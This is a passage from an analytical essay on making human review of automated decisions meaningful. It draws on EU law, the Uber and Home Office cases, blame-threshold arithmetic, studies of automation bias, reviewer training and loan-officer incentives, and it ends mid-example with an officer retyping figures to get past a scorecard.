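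IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that a French human rights group had complained on behalf of 171 drivers. Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that most suspensions were brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, according to Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*, so the finding may be overturned.

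An IO+ article describes the fine as a warning that token human review is no longer enough. That goes further than the authority's finding that nobody was involved at all. The 2023 ruling is more useful to a lender that wants to know how much its reviewers must do. But the fine is relevant to when review must happen. The authority treated a temporary suspension as a significant decision in its own right, because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing through the platform. If that holds on appeal, a review that takes place after the suspension but before the block becomes permanent is too late for the first decision. The same reasoning could apply to a bank that freezes an account automatically and has an employee look at it a week later.

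### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not a decision is solely automated. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing consumers' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. After a postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

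A bank with excellent reviewers may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but these duties still apply to it. The AI Act mostly secures the conditions for a good review, however. A system may satisfy Article 14, which concerns its design, even if the overseer who could reverse its output never opens the file. The resulting refusal would still be solely automated under the GDPR. According to its preamble, the Act doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people. The German banks' if-then systems may therefore be exempt, although the Act could cover a statistical credit score that feeds into them.

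Two European data protection bodies have tried to define what makes human oversight work. In a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, criticised simplistic assumptions about what people can notice and correct while monitoring a system. The Dutch data protection authority consulted in 2025 on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention, a term it also uses to cover a person's involvement before the decision. The Dutch regulator looks for reviewers with real authority to overrule the system, and warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can make their role merely symbolic.

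### Five questions for the severance case

The demands of these laws, rulings and guidance documents overlap, and can be reduced to five. The table applies them to two invented reviews of the application from the couple with the severance pay. An employee handles the application in both reviews.

| Item | What the reviewer needs | Strong review | Weak review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change this decision | An analyst may set the red light aside | An adviser can only confirm the red light or ask a superior to reopen the case |
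| Competence | An understanding of the system and of the subject | The analyst knows that the form has no field for severance pay and can judge a household budget | The adviser doesn't know why the light is red |
| Information | The facts behind the output, and relevant facts outside it | The analyst has the severance agreement, the pension letter and the couple's living costs | The adviser sees the colour and the requested amount |
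| Time | A review before the decision takes effect, and long enough to think | The analyst works through the figures before the bank replies | The adviser has two minutes, or looks again only after the refusal has gone out |
| Actual influence | An assessment that could change the result | The analyst decides on the evidence and records why | The adviser confirms every red light |

Meeting one item doesn't make up for lacking another. An analyst with full authority but only two minutes will probably follow the light, and an adviser who understands the couple's finances perfectly can't help them without the power to act. None of the documents sets a minimum time per case. The German analysts have ample time for each case, but a hiring manager with 400 applications would need several working days to spend even a few minutes on each.

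Actual influence is the hardest item to judge from outside, because it doesn't require an override. If the analyst finds that the severance pay covers the couple's rent and food but not the instalments as well, and refuses the loan, that is still a human decision. But a superior who reopens the case and approves the loan as a favour, without looking at the figures, has changed the outcome without assessing the case.

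If the bank relies on the weak review, the refusal is an automated decision. In Germany it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The bank would probably claim that automation is necessary for the contract, but that is hard to argue if its analysts already decide other applications individually. In Britain the bank could lawfully keep the automated refusal if it provided the safeguards. In both countries the couple could then ask for human intervention, but they would need to know they had that option.

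The five items also leave out motive. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of loans granted, or one who fears blame for a default, can have authority, training, the full file and enough time. Either could pass the legal test even if the incentive influenced the decision more than the pension letter did. The test covers only whether a person made the decision, so any limits on motive would have to come from other rules.

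### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks such rules can do harm even when lawmakers mean well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from several countries. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms, because they accept poor outputs and override good ones, and that neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. If the oversight doesn't work, he argues, the rule gives false assurance and lets an agency defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

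Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that Green's first claim is too sweeping. The trade credit experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that discretion helps where staff can learn things the algorithm cannot. But the study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues supports Green, since most of the judges' overrides made matters worse. The evidence shows that some reviewers improve some decisions, but a general oversight rule assumes more than that.

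Lawyers can also answer that lax legal tests are to blame for false assurance. Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's worry, but conclude that lawmakers should specify what the person is there to do and regulate the human and the machine as one system. If a court examines what reviewers actually do, whatever their job title, as the Amsterdam court did, a token reviewer has no legal value. But this works only when somebody brings a case. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the authority imposed its fine in 2026 for practices that Uber says it gave up years ago. Meanwhile, most of the employers the ICO spoke to sincerely believed that their managers were making the decisions.

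Green doesn't propose to remove the reviewer, so someone could still notice the couple's pension. He objects to using the reviewer's presence as the reason why the rest of the system is acceptable. Under his approach, a bank would have to show that its staff pick out applicants like the couple from among the red lights before it cited those staff in defence of its rules. An agency can't prove that its reviewers will do well before they have reviewed anything, but a trial on a limited number of cases would give it some evidence. Under data protection law, by contrast, whether the review was real usually comes up only after someone has complained about a refusal.

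## Giving reviewers the power, time and training to disagree

An analyst may have full authority to override a red light and still never do it. Automation bias explains some of this, because a reviewer who doesn't examine an output won't notice that it is wrong. But a reviewer who does notice may confirm it anyway, because wrongly overriding an output can have far worse consequences for the reviewer than wrongly agreeing with it.

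### The blame threshold

Suppose a reviewer believes an output has a probability p of being wrong. A reviewer who overrides a correct output faces a personal penalty a, such as a reprimand. The penalty for agreeing with a wrong output is b, which is often small because the reviewer can blame the system. The expected penalty is (1 − p)a for overriding and pb for agreeing, so a purely self-interested reviewer overrides only when p is greater than a / (a + b).

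If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a is nine times b, it is 90 percent, and the reviewer will confirm an output even when they think it is 80 percent likely to be wrong. The best threshold for the people affected depends on how much good a correct override does and how much harm a wrong one does, and the reviewer's personal costs need not reflect those amounts. Most reviewers also care about the applicant. Someone who would feel bad about turning away the couple with the severance pay has a higher b, and so a lower threshold, than the bank's rules alone would produce.

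Both penalties also depend on whether anyone discovers the mistake, and a bank rarely learns that it has refused a sound borrower. Suppose a reviewer loses 9 points of standing when a wrong override is discovered and 1 point when a wrong agreement is. Every default is discovered, but only one wrongful refusal in 20 is. For approving a loan against a red light, as in the couple's case, a is 9 and b is 0.05, so the reviewer risks less standing by overriding only when more than 99.4 percent sure that the light is wrong. For refusing a loan against a green light, a is 0.45 and b is 1, so that threshold falls to 31 percent.

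American bail judges show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites evaluations from across the country in which judges disproportionately overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained far more people than expected. Fear of blame may explain this, because a released defendant who commits a crime may end up in the news, while nobody hears about a detained one who would have returned to court. The judges may instead have believed that public safety deserved more weight than the tools' designers gave it.

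An employer can reduce the blame for overrides that go wrong by judging each one on what the reviewer knew at the time. If the analyst checked the pension letter and the household budget, and the couple default because the man later falls ill, the override was still sound. The employer can also increase the blame for wrongly confirming a refusal by examining some confirmed refusals as strictly as it examines overrides that went wrong. Removing all blame for overrides would go too far, because a self-interested reviewer would then override at the slightest doubt. The blame for each kind of mistake should be roughly in proportion to the harm it does to other people.

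### Reasons for only one of the answers

Many organisations require a written reason for an override but not for an agreement. Writing it takes effort r whether or not the override is right, so the threshold rises to (a + r) / (a + b). If a and b are both 1, an effort of 0.5 raises the threshold from 50 to 75 percent, and with an effort of 1 the reviewer never overrides. The requirement also raises a, because a supervisor can criticise the signed argument if an override goes wrong, whereas a reviewer who agreed has given no written argument to criticise.

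The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has such a rule for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The campaign group spent a year on freedom of information requests and complained to the ICO before the ministry disclosed how the tool works. The ministry's training materials mention recommendations about the residence scheme for EU citizens, immigration bail conditions and deportation. Officials also have to look out for errors in immigration records, which the group says have shown the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases.

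The Home Office defended IPIC in its evidence to the ICO. It described the tool as part of its "Business Rules programme", which suggests if-then rules, although Privacy International calls it AI. It said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that accepting a recommendation does not in itself trigger the action. The last point is a good one if somebody examines the case again before the Home Office acts, but the next official may assume that the first has already checked it. Even without a target, an official with a backlog saves time by accepting recommendations.

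Privacy International also objects that officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. The effect of this is less clear. An unsure official might reject a recommendation because a rejection is easier to correct. But an official who accepts one by mistake has less time to correct it, which could harm the migrant.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used for reviewing electronic monitoring. It argues that the human review is so weak that some decisions may be solely automated. The group also cites a statement on behalf of affected clients, which says that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. As of 30 May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* mentioned no decision by the regulator. The group's account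 of the disclosed documents shows that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, but it doesn't include a rejection rate or show how many wrong recommendations have gone through as a result.

A bank still needs reviewers' reasons for disagreeing so that it can tell exceptions from favours. It could keep that requirement and ask for something comparable when they agree. If both answers take the same effort, r drops out and the threshold returns to a / (a + b). But reviewers who confirm hundreds of outputs will start to paste in standard sentences. A short entry specific to the case, such as the fact that mattered most, is harder to copy and doesn't take much longer.

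### A questionnaire in Polish job centres

An override rate is available for Poland's job centres. In 2014 they began to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential", as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A clerk took each person through a closed questionnaire. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG. The software turned the answers into a score and the score into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Two percent of the unemployed fell into profile I, 65 percent into profile II and 33 percent into profile III.

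Clerks at Polish job centres could refuse the computer's result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider the decision in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned it. The Ministry of Labour had given them conflicting signals. It presented the tool as advisory and left the final say to staff, but it also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions, and every override makes decisions less standardised.

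Such a low rate would be fine if the questionnaire put 99 people in 100 into the right profile. That is hard to believe, because the form reduces a person's main obstacle to one of 22 answers. Still, the rate alone can't show how many profiles were wrong, and the reported reasons for it are better evidence. They also fit the blame formula. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that the tool left unemployed people without a right of appeal, so clerks were unlikely to be blamed for agreeing with a wrong profile. If b is only a hundredth of a, the threshold is 99 percent, even if the supervisor's displeasure is mild.

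The government later moved to scrap the system. If it had kept the system, protecting clerks from their supervisors would have solved only the smaller part of the problem, because the clerks' main difficulty was a lack of time.

### What the reviewer sees

A risk score appears more informative than a coloured light, which shows an adviser the result without the reasons. Green and Chen found that seeing a score can also change how people decide, as well as what they know. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online work platform. About half considered applications for a government home improvement loan, and half considered defendants awaiting trial. In the loan setting, some participants saw a machine-learning model's estimate of each applicant's risk of default, given in steps of ten percentage points and without a recommendation. Others saw only the applicant's profile.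 Within each group, some people estimated the risk and others decided on the loan. The researchers separated these tasks because asking for a risk estimate would itself have drawn attention to risk.

When participants saw the score, their average estimate of applicants' risk fell from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, and their estimates became more accurate. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it, although the lower estimates should have reduced it. The score had also changed how people weighed risk. For an applicant whose perceived risk was 30 percent, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7 to 18.8 percent. Using a simulation, Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen to 14.9 percent if the score had affected only people's estimates of risk. Including the change in how people weighed risk raised the simulated rate to 23.2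 percent. Participants didn't seem to notice this change, since those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk. The loan figures might also reflect a simpler habit of rejecting roughly the worst fifth of applicants, regardless of the numbers attached to them. In the bail cases, the score slightly reduced detention overall but made people react more strongly to differences in risk, and the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

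The participants were lay people who judged 30 or 40 short profiles in about 19 minutes and couldn't ask anyone a question. Loan officers may behave differently, but a bank that adds a risk score to the analyst's screen should still check both whether the analyst's forecasts improve and how refusals change. It might also display the chance of repayment next to the chance of default, or a reminder of what the loan is for, but Green and Chen did not test either.

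Showing reviewers the reasons behind an output seems more promising. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Tian Lu discusses a field experiment with loan officers who worked with a highly accurate algorithm. The experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who could see them did not disagree much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more often improved the decision. They spotted cases in which the factors seemed to contradict each other. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

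Suppose that, in the couple's case, the screen lists "no income" as the main reason for the red light and, further down, "high account balance". An analyst might notice the mismatch, ask where the money came from and learn about the severance pay. A red light without reasons would not prompt that question. Lu's result also counts against Ben Green's claim that explanations don't reliably improve oversight, but it is a single experiment, and the interview reports only the direction of the effects, not their size.

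How much a score influences decisions also depends on how the organisation uses it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. The researchers trained two machine-learning models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. When the two scores differed, the chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher if officers saw the higher score, a difference small enough to be due to luck.

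Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an extra point would still improve such an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them and discounted small differences. And because the officers saw a score for every applicant, the experiment doesn't contradict Green and Chen, who studied the effect of seeing a score at all.

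The result differs from Albright's finding that a lenient recommendation made bail judges considerably more lenient in marginal cases. The judges received a recommended decision, whereas the admissions officers received a rough score meant to help them decide which files needed attention. The officers also had essays and letters to read, and the university did not admit or reject anyone on the score alone. These differences may explain why the officers were harder to sway, but Lee and colleagues did not vary them.

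Reviewers who disagree with a score don't necessarily catch its errors. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. They also describe two more encouraging studies of child welfare services. In one, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, hotline workers followed the algorithm less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the other, by Cheng and colleagues, call screeners narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. Call screeners can check the score against things they hear about a family that the score may not reflect.

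### Recording a judgement first

A bank could ask the analyst for a short written judgement on the file and lock that judgement before displaying the algorithm's output. The analyst would at least form one opinion that the algorithm had not influenced. The record would also change the incentives. Normally nobody can tell a reviewer who thought an output was right from one who suspected it was wrong and kept quiet. With the record, an analyst who first wrote that the couple could afford the loan and then confirmed the refusal would have to explain the change of mind, which raises b.

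Reviewers can get around this. When the rules are simple, an experienced analyst can guess the colour of the light and write down a matching judgement. Others may stick to their first opinion because they have committed to it, even if the output is better. The procedure also takes time, so it suits an analyst with two files a day better than a hiring manager with 400 applications.

The wording of the first question also matters. Green and Chen designed their experiment on the assumption that asking about risk draws attention to it. If so, a bank that starts by asking reviewers for a probability of default may make them more cautious before they see any output. Factual questions seem safer and are more likely to bring out soft information. The analyst could note what the household will live on in a year, which documents prove it, and what the application form leaves out, without committing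 to a verdict. Neither Green and Chen nor Lee and colleagues tested the order of the steps, so a bank would do well to try its chosen order on part of its caseload first.

### How many cases a day

An override usually takes much longer than an agreement, so a reviewer may have time to look at every case but not to change any. Suppose it takes three minutes to check a case and another 40 to investigate one that looks wrong, by calling the applicant, reading the documents and working out a budget. One case in ten needs investigating. A reviewer with seven working hours can handle 60 cases, spending 180 minutes on checks and 240 on six investigations. With 100 cases, the checks take 300 minutes, and the reviewer can investigate only three of the ten doubtful ones. With 140 cases, the checks take the whole day, so the reviewer confirms every case without investigating any.

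The bank should therefore work out each reviewer's daily number of cases from the time that doubtful cases take. It can estimate how many doubtful cases there are by giving a few reviewers unlimited time for a week and counting the cases they want to pursue. If the daily number is too low for the bank's volume, it can hire more reviewers or refer fewer cases to them. If it raises the number instead, reviewers will investigate less, and the bank won't see this in its figures for completed reviews.

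Checking at speed is also unpleasant work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three experts from computer science and psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they used their knowledge of the model's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or when they concentrated on borderline grades. These are the opinions of a dozen people, and they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

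Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who list four requirements for an effective overseer. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own behaviour, and want to do the job properly. The first two are familiar from the legal tests. The third fails when a reviewer is exhausted after the hundredth file, and the fourth when the reviewer has learned that disagreement only brings trouble. The workshop participants also wanted a clear idea of their role, contact with colleagues, and a sense that they were contributing. A job that consists of clicking "confirm" offers little of this, even if the screen explains the output well.

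### Someone to refer the case to

A reviewer who is fairly sure that an output is wrong, but not sure enough to override it alone, needs a third option, such as referring the case to a specialist. Suppose again that a is 9 and b is 1, and that the burden of a referral on the reviewer, in time and perhaps embarrassment, is s. If s is 0.3, the reviewer agrees with the output when its chance of being wrong is below 30 percent, refers the case when the chance is between 30 and about 97 percent, and overrides the output above that. Without the specialist, the reviewer would agree with every output that had less than a 90 percent chance of being wrong. The reviewer gains from referring a case only if s is less than ab / (a + b), which is 0.9 in this example.

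Referral is easy when it takes a click and a sentence, and doesn't count against the reviewer if the specialist agrees with the algorithm. It is harder when it requires a form, a phone call to a busy superior and an apology if the algorithm was right. The German adviser who wants to contest a red light faces something closer to this, since the software automatically refers only yellow cases. If referral is too easy, though, reviewers will pass on every difficult case and the specialists will run out of time. A bank can limit this by asking the reviewer to state what looks wrong and what is missing from the file.

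The specialist needs less exposure to blame than the reviewer, as well as more knowledge. A specialist who faces the same blame for a failed override will apply the same 90 percent threshold, so the referral will only delay the case. It also helps if the person who receives the referral doesn't write the reviewer's appraisal. The Polish clerks feared their supervisors, so they probably wouldn't have referred cases to them. Where relations are better, a supervisor's approval can work, as De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of hotline workers shows. Approval also spreads the blame, because two people have signed the override.

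### Training that improves overrides

Green doubts that training reliably makes people better at overseeing algorithms, and general instruction about a system seems to achieve little. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who would see the scores first had to complete a tutorial on what the model predicted, what data it used and how accurate it was, and answer questions about the task correctly. The scores still changed how they weighed risk. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study had been trained to review every score, but only glanced at the red candidates. Reviewers can't judge from general knowledge of a system whether it is wrong about the person in the file, and they still need time to find out.

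A course should begin with a list of the system's known failures. For the German banks' rules, the list would include circumstances the form has no field for, such as severance pay, parental leave or a job that starts next month, and the light that each tends to produce. For a machine-learning model, it would include the kinds of applicants the model has little data on, such as new customers. The list should also cover the reviewers' own failures, such as the Chinese loan officers' poor results with borrowers who already had several loans. Whoever maintains the system has to update the list with each new version, or the reviewers will look for errors that no longer occur and miss the new ones.

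The reviewers then need to practise on real files, some in which the output was wrong and some in which it was right, and to learn the answer after each one. If half the outputs in the course are wrong, but only one in ten is wrong at work, reviewers will leave the course expecting too many errors. Wrong approvals are easy to collect. For wrong refusals, the bank can use the files of applicants who were first rejected, then accepted after a complaint or a manual review, and who repaid. Without these files, every error in the course would be a wrong approval, and the course would mainly teach reviewers to refuse.

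Gathering soft information also takes practice. In a role play, one person could be the man with the severance pay, who answers truthfully but doesn't mention the pension unless asked what he will live on next year. The reviewer has to ask, request documents that prove the answer, and work out whether the money will last. Another exercise could start from a green light and an applicant with a good salary who will retire soon. Reviewers should also practise disregarding information. Angelova and colleagues found that the less successful bail judges reacted more strongly to salient events, so a reviewer should be able to say how a fact affects repayment before using it.

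Training can raise the number of overrides without improving decisions. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases, of which the algorithm gets 100 wrong. It compares a course that tells reviewers to be more sceptical of the algorithm with one that teaches them its known failures and lets them practise.

| Result | Before training | After the sceptical course | After the course on known failures |
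|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 150 | 60 |
| Right overrides | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong overrides | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Errors left | 90 | 130 | 60 |

The sceptical course leaves more errors than the 100 the algorithm would have made alone, even though it triples the number of overrides and doubles the number of correct ones. A bank that counted only overrides, or only correct overrides, would think the course a success. The other course adds only ten overrides but removes a third of the remaining errors. To tell the two courses apart, the bank has to count correct and incorrect overrides separately, before and after the training, and preferably compare them with those of reviewers who haven't taken it yet.

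Lu's loan officers resemble the case in the last column of the table. When they could see the algorithm's reasons, their overrides improved but didn't become much more frequent, and Lu reports that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Arizona State University presents this as a case for encouraging officers to question the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't show that encouragement works. As Lu describes it, the experiment varied what the officers could see, not how they were trained. It does support teaching officers to look for specific contradictions in the reasons on the screen.

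Reducing blame alone has the same weakness as the sceptical course. It makes reviewers more willing to override the algorithm but doesn't help them recognise a wrong output. Better training achieves little if reviewers still need to be 90 percent sure before they dare to override. A bank that intends to do both should probably start with the training, and ease the consequences of failed overrides once its reviewers are right more often than not.

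## How sales and customer retention bend a reviewer's judgement

Sales targets and the wish to keep customers push a reviewer towards approving loans, whereas fear of blame usually makes the same reviewer cautious. Training does little to counter these pressures to approve. An analyst may know why a regular customer's application is weak and still approve it because the branch is two loans short of its monthly target.

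### Two conflicts of interest

A bonus for loan volume sets the reviewer's interest against the bank's. The bank wants loans that borrowers repay, but the reviewer earns the bonus when the bank makes the loan, and may have changed jobs by the time a borrower defaults.

Customer retention can put the firm's interests in conflict with the customer's, even when the reviewer acts faithfully for the firm. A bank, for example, earns money from a customer's current account, insurance and future mortgage as well as from the loan under review. It may therefore gain from granting a loan that the customer would be better off without. Tying the reviewer's pay to the bank's long-term profit would ease the conflict over loan volume, but it would give the reviewer another reason to keep such a customer.

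A single target can create conflicts of interest between the reviewer and the bank, and between the bank and the customer. Some German banks may set reviewers a target for the number of customers. A reviewer with this target gets credit for keeping a customer even if the bank does not benefit, and the bank may benefit even if the customer does not.

A bank's wish to retain customers can also help them. Suppose the couple with the severance pay have banked at the same branch for thirty years. The adviser wants to keep them, so he asks an analyst to look beyond the red light, and the analyst finds that their pension will cover the instalments. The loan is sound, so the wish to keep the couple has corrected a wrong rejection, although a stranger with the same papers might not have got a second look. If the pension is too small and the analyst approves the loan anyway, the bank keeps the couple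 for a year or two, and then they default in retirement.

### What a customer is worth

Suppose a bank earns €400 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses €3,600 if the borrower defaults. If the risk of default is p, the expected profit is 400(1 − p) − 3,600p, which falls to zero when p is 10 percent. A reviewer who considers only the profit on the loan approves applicants below that limit and refuses the rest. Now suppose the reviewer also counts €200 for keeping the customer, whether or not the borrower repays. The limit rises to (400 + 200) / (400 + 3,600), or 15 percent.

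Suppose the reviewer now approves 1,000 customers whose risk of default lies between 10 and 15 percent and averages 12.5 percent. The 875 who repay bring in €350,000 and the 125 who default cost €450,000, so the bank loses €100,000 on the loans. If each approval secures other business worth €200, the bank earns another €200,000 and comes out €100,000 ahead, but the 125 customers who default are harmed. If the customers would have stayed anyway, the €200 exists only in the reviewer's target. The bank then loses €100,000 plus any bonus it paid, and 125 customers still default.

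Even a bank with valuable customers will rarely gain the full €200 from an approval, because a customer who defaults is unlikely to bring in much other business. If the €200 comes only from customers who repay, the limit drops to 600 / 4,200, or 14.3 percent. Some customers also stay after a refusal. If only one in four would leave, the bank can still expect €150 from each customer it refuses. An approval has to be worth more than that, so the limit drops further, to 450 / 4,200, or 10.7 percent. A reviewer who always adds the full €200 would then approve many loans that leave the bank worse off, even counting customers' other business.

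Customers also have a limit, a risk of default above which a loan does them more harm than good on average. If a loan is worth €1,000 to someone who repays it, and default would do them €9,000 of harm, they too break even at a risk of 10 percent. A reviewer who approves them at 13 percent does them a disservice. If default would do them only €4,000 of harm, their limit is 20 percent, and the same approval benefits them on average.

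The arithmetic also shows whether an approval came from a closer look at the risk or was a favour to the customer. Suppose a scoring model puts the couple's risk of default at 30 percent because the form shows no income. If the pension letter lowers the analyst's estimate to 5 percent, the loan is worth making without the €200, and the wish to keep the couple as customers only gave the analyst a reason to spend time on the case. If the letter lowers the estimate to 13 percent, the loan is approved only because of the €200.

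### Paying loan officers by volume

In January 2005 one of the largest commercial banks in the United States changed how it paid about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division. It cut their fixed salary by 20 percent and added a bonus. The bonus score was based 50 percent on the amount lent, 25 percent on the number of loans, and 25 percent on the speed of decisions. To qualify, an officer had to keep unsatisfactory approvals, as judged in a later check, to 5 percent or less. Management hoped the officers would seek out new customers.

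*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares these officers with colleagues who stayed on a salary. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers in 2004 and 2005. A personnel database left over from a merger determined which officers got the bonus. The bank didn't assign the bonus at random, but the two groups' applications and decisions had looked similar in 2004, so a difference that appeared in 2005 probably came from the change in pay.

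These officers had wide discretion. Each one interviewed the applicant, looked up scores from the credit agency Experian, and rated the risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Software used that rating to suggest broad terms for the loan, and the officer and the branch manager then decided together. The officer's judgement therefore shaped both the software's suggestion and the decision whether to follow it.

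Officers on the bonus made 31 percent more loans, and their average loan was 15 percent larger. The number and quality of the applications they received did not rise, but they approved more of them. In 17.4 percent of their loans, they lent more than the applicant had requested, compared with about 3.5 percent in the comparison group. The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 4.3 percent.

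The credit scores and interest rates of approved loans had not changed, so the borrowers looked as good on paper as before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable soft information. They infer this by elimination, because the data do not show what the officers learned in their interviews. Larger loans explain part of the rise in defaults. Among salaried officers, a loan above the requested amount was 2.8 percentage points more likely to default than other loans, and among officers on the bonus it was 4.6 points more likely. The conflict between the officers and their bank therefore also affected some customers, who borrowed more than they had requested.

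The several versions of the study differ on some points. The abstracts of the working paper (revised in 2017) and the published article, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (2018), give the rise in defaults as 24 percent. An earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2013), gives 28 percent. Both figures fit the same data. The raw default rate was 5.2 percent under the bonus, 24 percent higher than the 4.2 percent in the comparison group. The statistical analysis estimated an increase of 1.2 percentage points, which is 28 percent of the 4.3 percent base. The two later abstracts also state that the officers "did attract new applications", but the tests in the working paper found no measurable increase.

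A third disagreement is harder to resolve. In the 2013 draft, the officers' own risk rating counted twice as much in approvals once they were on the bonus. In the later working paper, its weight fell by two thirds, to a level that chance could explain, while outside credit scores counted nearly twice as much. So in the draft officers rely more on their own judgement to push loans through, whereas in the later version they set it aside. The study is good evidence that volume pay produced more loans, larger loans and more defaults, but poor evidence on whether such pay makes reviewers use their discretion more or less. Both versions do find that the officers' ratings stopped predicting default under the bonus.

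In the draft, officers on the bonus were also more likely to approve an application in the second half of the month, when each extra loan added more to their pay, and the loans they made late in the month defaulted more often. Salaried officers showed no such pattern. The difference is hard to explain as honest judgement, because applicants' soft information doesn't improve later in the month. The draft cites a similar finding by Tzioumis and Gee on mortgages.

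Officers who had been at the bank longer than most approved 2.5 percentage points more applications under the bonus than their colleagues. Agarwal and Ben-David suggest that these officers worried less about their careers. That fits the idea of a blame threshold, since an officer with a secure position has less to fear from a loan that fails. It also means easing the fear of blame may lead to more bad approvals where a bonus rewards volume, because the fear was preventing some of them.

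The branch managers didn't stop any of this, although they took part in every decision and their own careers depended on how the loans turned out. Perhaps they relied on the officer's account of the interview. The bank's risk managers, who checked the results monthly, noticed that defaults were higher than expected and advised ending the scheme, and the bank went back to fixed salaries in 2006.

The scheme had not obviously failed by then. According to the draft, the average loan made under the bonus still earned money because few borrowers defaulted in those years. The riskiest loans lost money because their interest rates were barely higher than those of safe loans. A manager who looked only at total lending and average profit would have thought the scheme was a success. Similarly, the bank in the invented example can profit from its lending overall while losing money on customers above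 the 10 percent limit.

Paying officers by volume also made it harder for the bank to predict defaults. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a statistical model to the bank's 2004 loans and used it to predict which 2005 loans would default. It worked for the salaried officers' loans but failed for those of officers on the bonus, chiefly where the loan was larger than the applicant had requested. The 2004 data contained no loans on such terms. A bank that changes its reviewers' pay may therefore find that a scoring tool it has relied on for years is no longer accurate, even though the applicants are the same.

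### Retyping the figures until the loan passes

A bank could respond by taking away its officers' discretion, as a major European bank had done for its consumer loans. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 applications that 5,634 of that bank's officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. A scorecard added up five partial scores, including an outside credit score and a financial score for income, expenses, assets and debts, and turned the total into a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The software rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override the rejection or add soft information.

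But the officer could change the figures and ask for a new rating. Officers did this often enough that the average application went through the scorecard 1.83 times. On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a net income of €1,900 a month. The rating came out at 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a rating of 11. Then the officer rejected the loan by hand and changed the debts to €19,000. When that led to another automatic rejection, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

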